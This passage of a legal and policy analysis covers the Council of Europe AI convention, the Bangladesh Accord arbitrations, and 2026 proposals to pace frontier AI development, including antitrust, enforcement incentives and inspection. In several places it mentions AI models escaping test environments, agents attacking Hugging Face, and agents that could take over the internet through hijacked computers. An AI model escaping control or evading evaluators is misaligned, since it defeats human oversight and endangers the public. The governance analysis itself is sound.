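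The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, was dissatisfied with the private-sector clause. It approved the draft unanimously in April 2024 but regretted the imbalance between public and private actors, as Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* reports. The Assembly had always held that a binding treaty should include private actors. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, from CAIDP, an American non-profit that works on AI policy, calls the difference in treatment a potentially significant loophole. The Assembly also urged member states to close this loophole by applying the convention fully to companies, according to Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application*.

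The critics are right about the text. Article 34 forbids nearly all reservations, the statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty, yet Article 3 lets a state avoid applying the main duties to most companies. The best defence of this clause is that it probably made signing easier for governments with no general AI law, such as the United States. But more than two years later, the United States has signed the convention without ratifying it, so the concession has not yet created any duty to regulate American developers.

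### What happens when a party does not comply

Representatives of the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which receives their reports and discusses how to apply the convention. It has no fixed timetable, and the Secretary General calls a meeting when necessary or when most of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers ask for one. The Conference can recommend how to interpret vague terms such as "adequate". Parties should consider these recommendations in good faith, but they are not binding. The voting rules are unsettled. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its members, and the parties will have to agree on this by consensus.

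A party that promises to regulate developers and then does nothing breaks international law, and the other parties can demand that it comply. The Conference can help them reach a friendly settlement but cannot rule on who is right. Article 29 leaves the parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so one government cannot take another to court under the convention unless both agree. The convention provides for no fines or trade measures. The Conference may restrict a state's participation if the Council of Europe has expelled it for serious violations of the organisation's basic principles, but not just for breaching this convention.

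General treaty law sometimes lets states suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach. Suspending this convention would be a weak threat, because the suspending state would mainly withdraw protection from its own residents. Governments also have little to gain from disputing how another state protects its own people, unless the danger crosses borders.

People harmed by AI may have a better remedy under an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. If a member state's failure to regulate a developer violated someone's right to life or privacy, that person could eventually sue the state in the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding. The AI convention preserves this option but gives the court no new powers. The United States and Japan cannot be sued in that court.

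### Dangerous models in training

Even if it were in force, the convention could do little at present about a company that is training a dangerous model. It covers the whole life of an AI system, including model building and fine-tuning, according to the explanatory report. But the research exception removes much of this coverage until the developer makes the system available. Training that lets a model act on outside computers might count as an activity similar to testing, while training on stored text probably would not. Once the developer releases the model, the convention in principle also applies to its design and development, but by then it may be too late to act.

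The convention also sets no limit on computing power or dangerous abilities. Article 16 mentions bans and moratoriums, but it requires each party only to "assess the need" for them, and only for "certain uses" of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply by considering a ban and deciding that none was necessary. A stricter government could prohibit a dangerous training run, but it could do that without a treaty.

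The convention would be more useful for sharing information. Parties must exchange relevant information "as appropriate" about significant risks, including those that arise in private companies and, despite the research exception, in research. If Norway learned that a model had escaped during a test, it would have a legal reason to warn the other parties, although "as appropriate" leaves it some choice about what to pass on.

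Parties could also add a protocol, a further treaty with specific limits on training, much as the Montreal Protocol added firm limits to the earlier ozone convention. If the Council of Europe drafted the protocol, the organisation's statute would exclude military systems. China did not take part in negotiating the convention, so it could join only by invitation once the convention is in force, and every existing party would have to consent.

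### The six questions

1. **Source of the duty.** The source is a treaty, which will bind the states that ratify it and the EU once it enters into force. It had two of the five ratifications it needs by early December 2026, so it bound nobody yet. A developer's duty can come only from national or EU law.
2. **Precision.** The duties to make a declaration, file reports and set up an oversight body are clear. The duties on safety and transparency are so broad that only a government that did almost nothing would plainly breach them.
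3. **Who decides.** Each party appoints its own overseer. The Conference of the Parties can advise, but no international court or regulator has automatic authority to rule on a breach.
4. **Consequences.** A breach is a legal wrong between states, and the convention attaches no penalty to it. A company faces whatever penalties national law provides.
5. **Leaving or rewriting.** A party can leave without giving a reason, and its exit takes effect between three and four months after it gives notice. It can change its declaration on private companies at any time, but every party must accept an amendment to the text.
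6. **Protection.** The convention mainly protects people affected by AI. It encourages governments to let developers test systems in controlled environments under official supervision, which may give them some legal certainty. It offers no antitrust exemption and little security against rivals, since each state may treat its own companies differently.

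## The Bangladesh Accord, a contract among companies enforced by arbitration

The Council of Europe's convention can bind companies only through national law, but a contract directly binds the companies that sign it. Clothing brands signed such a contract in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April and killed at least 1,138 people. The owners of the building's five garment factories had ignored cracks in the structure, and auditors who inspected the factories for foreign brands had overlooked them, according to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Thirteen years after Rana Plaza disaster*.

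Before the collapse, unions and campaigners had asked brands to sign a binding safety agreement. Gap helped to write it, but decided in October 2012 to rely on its own monitoring instead. Clean Clothes Campaign's *History Bangladesh Safety Accord* criticises that monitoring for having no transparency and no role for workers. The collapse changed many brands' minds, and three weeks later they began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. IndustriALL counts 43 brands from 13 countries at the start, and the number later passed 200. Opinio Juris' *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* (2013) reported that H&M, Marks & Spencer and Tesco joined early, while Walmart and Gap stayed out.

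### What the brands promised

Brands and unions signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), but factories did not. Each brand promised the unions that it would make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs.

A chief safety inspector, who could not also work for a brand, union or factory, chose the building inspectors. The chief inspector had to make all reasonable efforts to cover every factory within two years. After each visit, the chief inspector had to send a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publish it within six. The committee that ran the Accord could not interfere with inspections or hold back reports unless it had clear evidence that the chief inspector was corrupt or incompetent.

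If an engineer found that a factory had no fire doors, the brands that bought from it had to require it to install them by a set date. They also had to agree to prices that let the factory afford the work, or help in some other way, such as with a loan. If the factory refused, the brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

The brands paid for the inspection programme in proportion to how much they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. They also agreed to keep up their orders from their main suppliers for at least two years, as long as the business remained viable. Without that promise, a brand could have avoided the cost of unsafe factories by moving its orders to another country.

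Brands and unions had three seats each on the steering committee, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labour agency, provided a neutral chair.

### How a contract gets legal force across borders

National contract law already made the brands' promises binding, so the Accord needed no new statute or treaty. Enforcement was difficult because the unions were in Switzerland, the factories in Bangladesh and the brands in many other countries.

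The Accord settled disputes through arbitration, in which the parties choose private judges and agree in advance to accept their ruling. A dispute went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, whose decision was final. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries must enforce foreign arbitral awards, except on narrow grounds such as an unfair procedure. The unions could therefore ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce an award. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) made this point about the earlier proposal.

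### The two arbitrations

The unions brought claims against two brands in July and October 2016. They alleged that both had failed to make suppliers finish repairs on time and had not agreed terms that let those suppliers pay for the work. They asked the arbitrators to declare the brands in breach and to make them put the cost of repairs in escrow. They also sought extra pay for workers who had worked in dangerous buildings. Both brands denied breaking the Accord.

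The brands first argued that the arbitrators could not hear the claims. The Accord allowed an appeal from a "decision" of the steering committee, and the committee had not decided whether either brand was at fault. In one case, its three brand members had voted against the unions' complaint and its three union members for it.

The arbitrators rejected this argument in September 2017. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), they reasoned that the Accord did not specify what a decision had to contain, and that a 21-day limit left little time for a detailed judgment. They found it enough that the committee had investigated both complaints and recorded its conclusion in writing. The ruling was important because brands held half the votes, so if a tie had blocked arbitration, they could have prevented any claim against a brand by voting together.

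Levine and Ambast (2020), in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, point out other gaps in the arbitration clause. It did not say who would appoint the presiding arbitrator if the parties disagreed, where the arbitration would legally take place, or which country's law applied. It referred to a United Nations model law written for legislatures, not to a set of rules for running a case. The two sides agreed on most of these points and chose the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, an intergovernmental body, to administer the cases, but they never agreed on whether Dutch or Bangladeshi law governed the Accord. A less cooperative brand could have caused long delays.

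The unions wanted the arbitration to be public, while the brands wanted to keep even its existence secret. The arbitrators allowed the publication of basic information and redacted orders but kept the brands' names confidential, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Decision on Admissibility of Claims and Confidentiality* (2017). This protected the brands from much of the bad publicity that is usually the main penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge.

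Both brands settled before a hearing on whether they had broken the Accord. The first settled in December 2017, on terms that remain confidential (Freshfields, *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*). The second settled in January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their written reply, according to the unions' lawyers at Covington (2018). It agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund that supports the unions' work (IndustriALL, *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*, 2018). The arbitrators closed both cases that July, after the brands had met all the terms (UNI Global Union, *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases—resulting in millions-of-dollars in settlements—officially closed*, 2018).

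The $2 million is no more than about $13,000 per factory. Akarinohon's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, an online encyclopedia article, repeats an early estimate that repairs would cost about $500,000 on average. But the unions' claim seems to have had an effect well before the settlement. When they filed it, none of the second brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs. A year later, one supplier had gone from completing roughly 50% of its repairs to more than 90%, though many others were still near 50%.

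### Repairs, delays and local control

By January 2018, inspectors had visited more than 1,800 factories and found over 118,500 hazards. Factories had fixed 83% of the hazards from the first round of inspections. By the end of June 2026, inspectors had confirmed repairs for 81% of 156,325 hazards at 1,773 factories, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The two rates are not directly comparable, because the later one includes hazards that inspectors found on return visits, and the counting method changed in 2026.

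These figures cover fire, electrical and structural safety. Boiler repairs are far behind, with 13% confirmed, although regular follow-up inspections began only in June 2025.

The original deadline for finishing all repairs was May 2018. Eight years later, International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* acknowledged that hundreds of factories still had work to do. Cost is one reason. Factory owners had to make the repairs, and the duty on brands to make this "financially feasible" is hard to measure, since a brand can always say that the prices it pays are high enough. The owners also had no seat on the steering committee.

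Many factory owners and officials in Bangladesh resented the programme because they thought foreign brands and unions were doing the state's work. In 2018 the country's High Court ordered the Accord's local office to close, in a case brought by a garment factory. The Accord appealed, and in May 2019 it reached a deal with the manufacturers' association to operate for another 281 days, as Just Style reported. A new Bangladeshi organisation, the RMG Sustainability Council, then took over the inspections. Manufacturers, brands and unions run it together under a government licence, according to Textile Focus' *Inheritance to Influence*.

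### A weaker rival

Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. But no union was a party to its members' agreement, so workers' representatives could not take a retailer to arbitration.

When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. That is a good result for the weaker agreement, and it suggests that commercial pressure from buyers was a major reason factories made repairs in both programmes. However, many factories supplied members of both groups and so had to satisfy the Accord's inspectors too. The Alliance's record therefore doesn't show what would have happened without the Accord.

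The Accord has lasted longer. Its members replaced it in 2018 with a second agreement, which repaired the arbitration clause by specifying Dutch law, The Hague and a proper set of arbitration rules. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reported that in 2021, when the second agreement was about to expire, unions feared that the new Bangladeshi council would not hold individual brands to binding duties. Brands and unions therefore signed a separate contract, the International Accord. It had 77 brands when it took effect, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*, and 300 from 26 countries by September 2026, according to the International Accord.

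The current contract also covers Pakistan. Four brands, including Hugo Boss and LPP, have said they will not sign the renewed agreement there, and IndustriALL calls their refusal "completely unacceptable". The Bangladesh agreement is due for renewal at the end of 2026. Maquila Solidarity Network, which signed as a witness, wants the next version to cover heat stress and earlier stages of production, such as spinning and dyeing.

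### An outline for AI companies

The five developers who pledged to test their models for biological-weapon risks could use much of the Accord's structure to turn that pledge into a contract, but they would have to write most of the safety rules themselves.

The duties would have to be measurable, because an arbitrator could hardly enforce a promise to test "as appropriate". A better clause would require a laboratory chosen by an independent inspector to test every model before release and before its developer's staff use it widely. An annex would list the tests and the results that oblige a company to hold a model back. The contract could also require each company to tell the inspector within 24 hours if a model escaped from a test environment. The Accord's inspectors could apply recognised building standards, but AI has no equally settled standards, so a technical panel would need the power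 to update the annex without every company's consent.

Somebody must also want to enforce the contract. If only the five developers signed, each might ignore the others' breaches in the hope that they would ignore its own. A non-profit set up to represent the public could sign as the other party, with the right to bring claims. It would need its own money so that it didn't have to depend on lawyers working for free, as the unions in the Bangladesh cases did. The developers could fund it several years in advance. English and American courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, so the non-profit should take on duties too, such as administering the scheme and protecting the companies' secrets.

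Inspectors would need access to unreleased models, test records and the staff who ran the tests. The EU's rules for evaluating models already describe this kind of access in detail. As in Bangladesh, companies should not be able to choose which models inspectors examine or to block a report. Inspectors could leave out details that would help an attacker, but would still publish whether the company had passed.

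Arbitration would suit companies from several countries, and the home countries of the original Seoul signatories all belong to the New York Convention on enforcing foreign arbitral awards. Some of these countries, including the United States and China, enforce only awards from disputes that their law treats as commercial, so the contract should state that the parties regard their relationship as commercial.

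The slowness of arbitration would be a problem for an AI contract. In the first Bangladesh case, the tribunal took almost seven months to set up and another seven to establish that it could hear the claim. A developer could train and release a model in that time. The contract should therefore name a standing arbitrator who could, within days and before a full hearing, order a company to hold a model back. It should also allow a claim to proceed if the steering committee is deadlocked.

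The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for the other party's loss, but a non-profit body loses nothing when a developer skips a test. The contract would therefore have to let arbitrators order the test or delay the release. It could also require the developer to deposit money at the start and forfeit it after a breach, though courts in some countries will not enforce a forfeiture that is out of proportion to the interest it protects.

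Finally, the contract needs a fixed term, because a company that can leave at any time will leave when the rules become expensive. The first Accord ran for five years and had no clause for leaving early. AI developers might accept only two or three years because the technology changes so quickly.

### How far the comparison holds

The unions already existed, represented millions of workers and had an obvious interest in factory safety. No organisation represents everyone a dangerous AI model might harm. A new body could have the same legal right to sue, but it would have no members who could strike, and companies that fund it might try to influence whom it appoints.

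Defects in a building are also easier to see than defects in a model. An engineer can photograph a locked exit and return a month later to check that it is open. A model may fail a test of dangerous knowledge only because the tester prompted it badly, and Anthropic found that even long laboratory studies of biological risk gave ambiguous results. Arbitrators could easily decide whether a company had run a required test, but they would find it much harder to decide whether its safeguards were good enough.

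The greatest difference between the Accord and an agreement among AI developers is who bears the burden. The brands restricted their suppliers, and if one factory failed an inspection they could buy shirts from another. AI developers would be restricting their own main product, which could cost them billions of dollars. Competition law might also forbid some of what they agreed to.

A closer copy of the Accord would treat AI developers the way the Accord treats factories. Banks, hospitals and other large customers would sign a contract with a public-interest body, promising to buy AI services only from developers that accept inspections and fix the problems inspectors find. Each customer would give up relatively little, since it could switch to another developer. The contract would make refusing inspection expensive for a developer, but it would not stop one from training a dangerous model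 for its own use.

Companies that stay out of an agreement also matter more in AI than in the garment industry. Gap's absence from the Accord did not make a factory that supplied H&M any less safe. Four AI developers could bind themselves by contract to hold back a dangerous model, but they could not make a fifth sign, and if it released a similar model, the public would face much the same danger.

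### The six questions

1. **Source of the duty.** The source is a contract, which national law makes binding on the brands that signed it. Factories owe the unions nothing under it, and face only the demands that brands make of them.
2. **Precision.** The deadlines for reports and repairs are clear. The duty to make repairs "financially feasible" is much vaguer.
3. **Who decides.** An independent inspector decides what a factory must repair. The steering committee considers complaints against brands, and arbitrators have the final word.
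4. **Consequences.** Arbitrators can make awards that courts in most countries will enforce. Both brands in the 2016 cases settled, one for $2.3 million, so the arbitrators never ruled on whether either had broken the Accord.
5. **Leaving or rewriting.** A brand can refuse to sign or to renew, but it cannot rewrite the contract alone. The first Accord bound its signatories for five years.
6. **Protection.** Brands get some security against rivals, because competitors that sign accept the same duties. They also get confidentiality about which factories supply them. Suppliers got two years of fairly steady orders, and workers got safer buildings and the right to refuse unsafe work without losing pay.

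## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI development

Between July and November 2026, employees of AI companies, several chief executives and more than 20 national leaders called for tighter control of frontier AI, and many of them wanted to slow its development. Supporters call this slowdown "pacing", meaning that AI keeps improving, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. None of the proposals had created a legal duty by early December, though some would if a legislature or a group of states adopted them.

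### The July letter and the September plan

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of several developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the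 Frontier*).

The letter is a petition. The signatories did not promise to slow down, and the government has no duty to answer them. The letter's modest request probably helped attract so many names, because someone who thinks a slowdown is premature can still want the means to carry one out.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

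He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

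Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, but the commitment is voluntary and Anthropic can withdraw it. Developers could put agreed limits into a contract, though Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. An understanding between governments would bind them only if they made it a treaty.

### The November outline

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible federal law. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail. A developer would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government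 could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

The most novel element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend this period substantially. If a developer finished such a model on 1 March, a 60-day rule would bar its researchers from using it to help design the next one until 30 April. The developer could still sell the model to customers during that time, if the other rules allowed.

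A statute like this would bind every developer it covered. It would also go well beyond California's SB 53, which a developer mostly satisfies by following its own framework. Amodei wants legislation because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

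On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's plan for a global pact.

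### Calls for an international agreement

Twenty-two leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. They came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. Nobody signed for the United States, China or Britain.

They called on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory" testing before release and independent evaluation. But a company can rewrite its own protocol, so testing would be mandatory only if a government required it. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call is a political declaration, and a government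 could meet this last request by considering such an institution and then rejecting it.

Other proposals would use treaties. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), Harold Koh, formerly the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Beatrice Walton argued that the technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. A chief executive's warning has no legal force, so states would have to make the binding rules.

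*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) had already suggested a treaty under which training above a set amount of computing would require strict oversight. Auditors would examine models, information security and company governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Treaties rarely delegate this much authority, since most states keep such decisions for themselves. Each member would still need a national law requiring its developers to obey a pause.

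Members could pressure a country that refused to join by restricting trade with it, as parties to the Montreal Protocol did. For example, they could refuse to sell it advanced AI chips. This would penalize the country for staying out, but it would not make the treaty binding on it. The pressure would work better against a country that depends on imported chips than against one that can make its own.

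### What the United States and China have agreed

A treaty that left out either the United States or China would not cover many of the leading developers. So far, the two governments seem to have agreed only on ways to communicate. According to a footnote by Amodei, the White House took steps during a Chinese state visit in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Neither government is known to have accepted a limit on training, inspections of its developers or a duty to stop a dangerous model.

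A hotline could still be valuable. If a Chinese model escaped and began attacking American hospitals, a quick warning might help engineers contain it and stop officials from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in June 1963. It did not limit any weapons, but less than two months later the two countries signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. This shows that rivals can move quickly from a hotline to a treaty when both want to, although the hotline did not cause the treaty.

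Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls on chips. This would protect the American lead, but the United States could not then offer to relax the controls, which is one of the main things China might want from a deal. It could still offer restraint by American developers, which China may value if it fears losing the race.

### Why competitors may not simply agree to slow down

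The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors plainly agree to limit output, American courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. If five developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their customers would have fewer and weaker products to choose from. The developers' lawyers could not be confident that a judge would treat the deal as a safety measure.

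A good motive is not a sufficient defence. In 1978 a professional society argued before the US Supreme Court that it forbade its engineers to compete on price because price competition would lead to careless work and dangerous structures. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer that blames racing for unsafe AI would be making a similar argument.

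Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated, verified pause of the kind Anthropic had raised. A company can be fined up to $100 million for a criminal violation, an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Prosecutors may be unlikely to charge companies that openly announce a pause for safety reasons, but customers who say the delay cost them money can sue regardless of what prosecutors decide.

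Much of what the companies have done so far carries little antitrust risk. American law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together, even for a rule that would restrict competition. Anthropic's six-week delay was its own decision. A statute that ordered each developer to wait would not require an agreement among them.

### What an antitrust exemption would do

An antitrust exemption would let competitors make an agreement without fear of these penalties, but would not oblige them to make one or keep it. It could help them bind themselves, because courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law. With an exemption, developers could put a pause into a contract and let arbitrators enforce it, as the clothing brands did with their agreement in Bangladesh.

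Short of a general antitrust exemption, Congress could create safe harbours for safety work or copy the exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats, as an article in Lawfare suggests. The article says that even the perception that enforcers might act can deter cautious companies from cooperating. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) says that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage cooperation such as joint testing, information sharing and pooling resources.

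Some lawyers may think that no antitrust exemption is necessary. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing law can already accommodate genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation, or whether companies need clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies. The FTC and the Justice Department had invited comments between February and April on new guidance for competitors, according to Alden Abbott's submission, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026). Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test results, but it would be a weak basis for delaying products together because it does not bind courts or stop private lawsuits.

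A narrow antitrust exemption might cover a waiting period that a public agency had approved, expire after two years, and leave agreements on prices, wages and customers illegal. It would protect developers only under American law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million after they and Daimler agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers that sell in Europe would also need the Commission's assurance.

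### Why the FTC chair doubted the companies

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him as casting doubt on the companies' sincerity.

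His suspicion has a sound basis in economics. Regulation can keep out new competitors by raising their costs, and an exemption can let existing companies stop competing with each other. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and the Trump administration had called the effort "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

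But a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown might also request both legislation and an antitrust exemption, because legislation takes time and the company would need legal cover for any agreement with rivals in the meantime. Making both requests therefore reveals little about a company's motives. The breadth of the exemption is better evidence, since companies don't need permission to fix prices in order to delay a training run.

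In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

### What else companies would get

A statute could help developers most by assuring them that their rivals are also bound. Axios described the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing even though all would prefer a slower pace. A federal law would remove much of this problem within the United States, but it would not restrain a developer that neither operates nor sells there.

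Under Amodei's outline, the government could block a model only through a "well-defined administrative process", which would also give companies a fair procedure. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over judgement calls, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor.

Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could go further in most areas.

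A promise to preempt state law would be worth more to developers that dislike following different rules in different states. Anthropic had accepted some preemption in June, though its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says preemption should be "surgical" and limited to the safety functions a federal law covers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, specified preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors on which the rest of the proposal would depend. If Congress enacted preemption before settling those details, companies would be protected from state laws before anyone could enforce their federal duties.

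### Whether cheating would pay

The value of these protections can affect whether a company obeys. Suppose a law limits training, and a developer could gain *G* by secretly exceeding the limit. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch it, *F* the fine, and *R* the value of the protection it would then lose, such as an antitrust exemption. Cheating does not pay if

*G* < *p* × (*F* + *R*)

In an invented example, a developer with an annual turnover of $60 billion would gain $5 billion by cheating and has a one-in-two chance of being caught. The fine is 3% of turnover, the same rate as the EU's maximum, or $1.8 billion, so the expected fine is only $0.9 billion. To deter the developer, the fine and the lost protection must together exceed $10 billion, so the protection must be worth more than $8.2 billion.

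| Chance of being caught | Protection must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 25% | $18.2 billion |
| 50% | $8.2 billion |
| 75% | $4.9 billion |
| 100% | $3.2 billion |

At this level, the fine would not deter the developer even if inspectors were certain to catch it. Better inspection and a larger fine would both help a great deal. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine of more than $10 billion, about 17% of turnover, would deter the developer without any protection. In June, Anthropic proposed penalties tied to global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

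Protection counts towards *R* only if the regulator can take it away from a company that cheats. The regulator can revoke an exemption, but it can't easily lift the other developers' limits to punish one offender, because that would restart the race.

None of this affects whether the rule is law. The statute would still bind the developer if the protection were worth nothing, though breaking the law might then be profitable. If the White House offered $20 billion in benefits to companies that kept its accord, they would probably keep it, but it would still be voluntary.

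The calculation leaves out the chance that an honest company is punished by mistake, which makes honesty less rewarding. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes it. If that chance is 5% in the example, cheating raises the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points instead of 50, and the protection must be worth about $9.3 billion. The post also points out that companies must want to join a voluntary scheme, and that a heavy fine may put them off.

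The formula has other omissions that may be more serious. A developer might be caught only after its secret model had given it a lasting lead, or might expect a gain so large that no realistic fine would deter it. On the other hand, employees might refuse to cheat, and executives might fear prison or disgrace. The formula also ignores harm to everyone else. If a training run could kill thousands of people, a government should want the power to stop it, however large the fine afterwards.

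### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors' chance of detecting a violation depends on what they can see. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators with an employee's access could read the records of a training run, watch safety tests and ask engineers what they had skipped. To check that a developer had observed a waiting period, they would need the date when training ended and a log of what the model had done since.

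Evaluators would have trouble deciding when the waiting period applies. It covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make a series of small improvements and argue that none of them qualified. Evaluators might also miss a researcher who asked the new model for an idea and then typed the code alone. They could not inspect a project that the company had hidden from them.

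Inspectors would learn much less from outside a data centre than from inside it. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its electricity use suggests how many chips it contains, but the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

Arms control offers an encouraging precedent, though AI models are harder to inspect than missiles. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to the other's sites. Inspectors can count missiles and watch someone cut them up, but a model's weights are a file that a developer can copy to another building before the inspectors arrive. An AI treaty could therefore probably limit chips and large training runs more easily than it could ensure that nobody keeps a forbidden model.

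Even perfect verification would show only that a company had followed the rules. If the required tests are poor, a dangerous model can pass them without anyone cheating.

### Secrecy for what inspectors see

Evaluators who can verify a pause can also see training methods, model weights and release plans that would be valuable to a rival. If they worked at several developers, they might pass secrets from one to another, even by accident. That could also create an antitrust problem, since competitors can exchange forbidden information through a go-between.

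A law could forbid evaluators from disclosing what they learn, bar them from joining a competitor for a time, and require model weights to stay on the developer's own machines. It should not let companies hide the results, because the public needs to know whether a developer passed its inspection and whether a model escaped. The public can know both without seeing the code.

International inspection is harder, because the United States would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials read the weights of its best models. Chemical weapons inspectors partly solve a similar problem through managed access. The country they visit may cover sensitive equipment and remove confidential papers, but it must then show in another way that it is hiding nothing illegal. For AI, inspectors might run agreed tests on a sealed computer that reports only the scores. Engineers would have to persuade both sides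 that the computer was running the real model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

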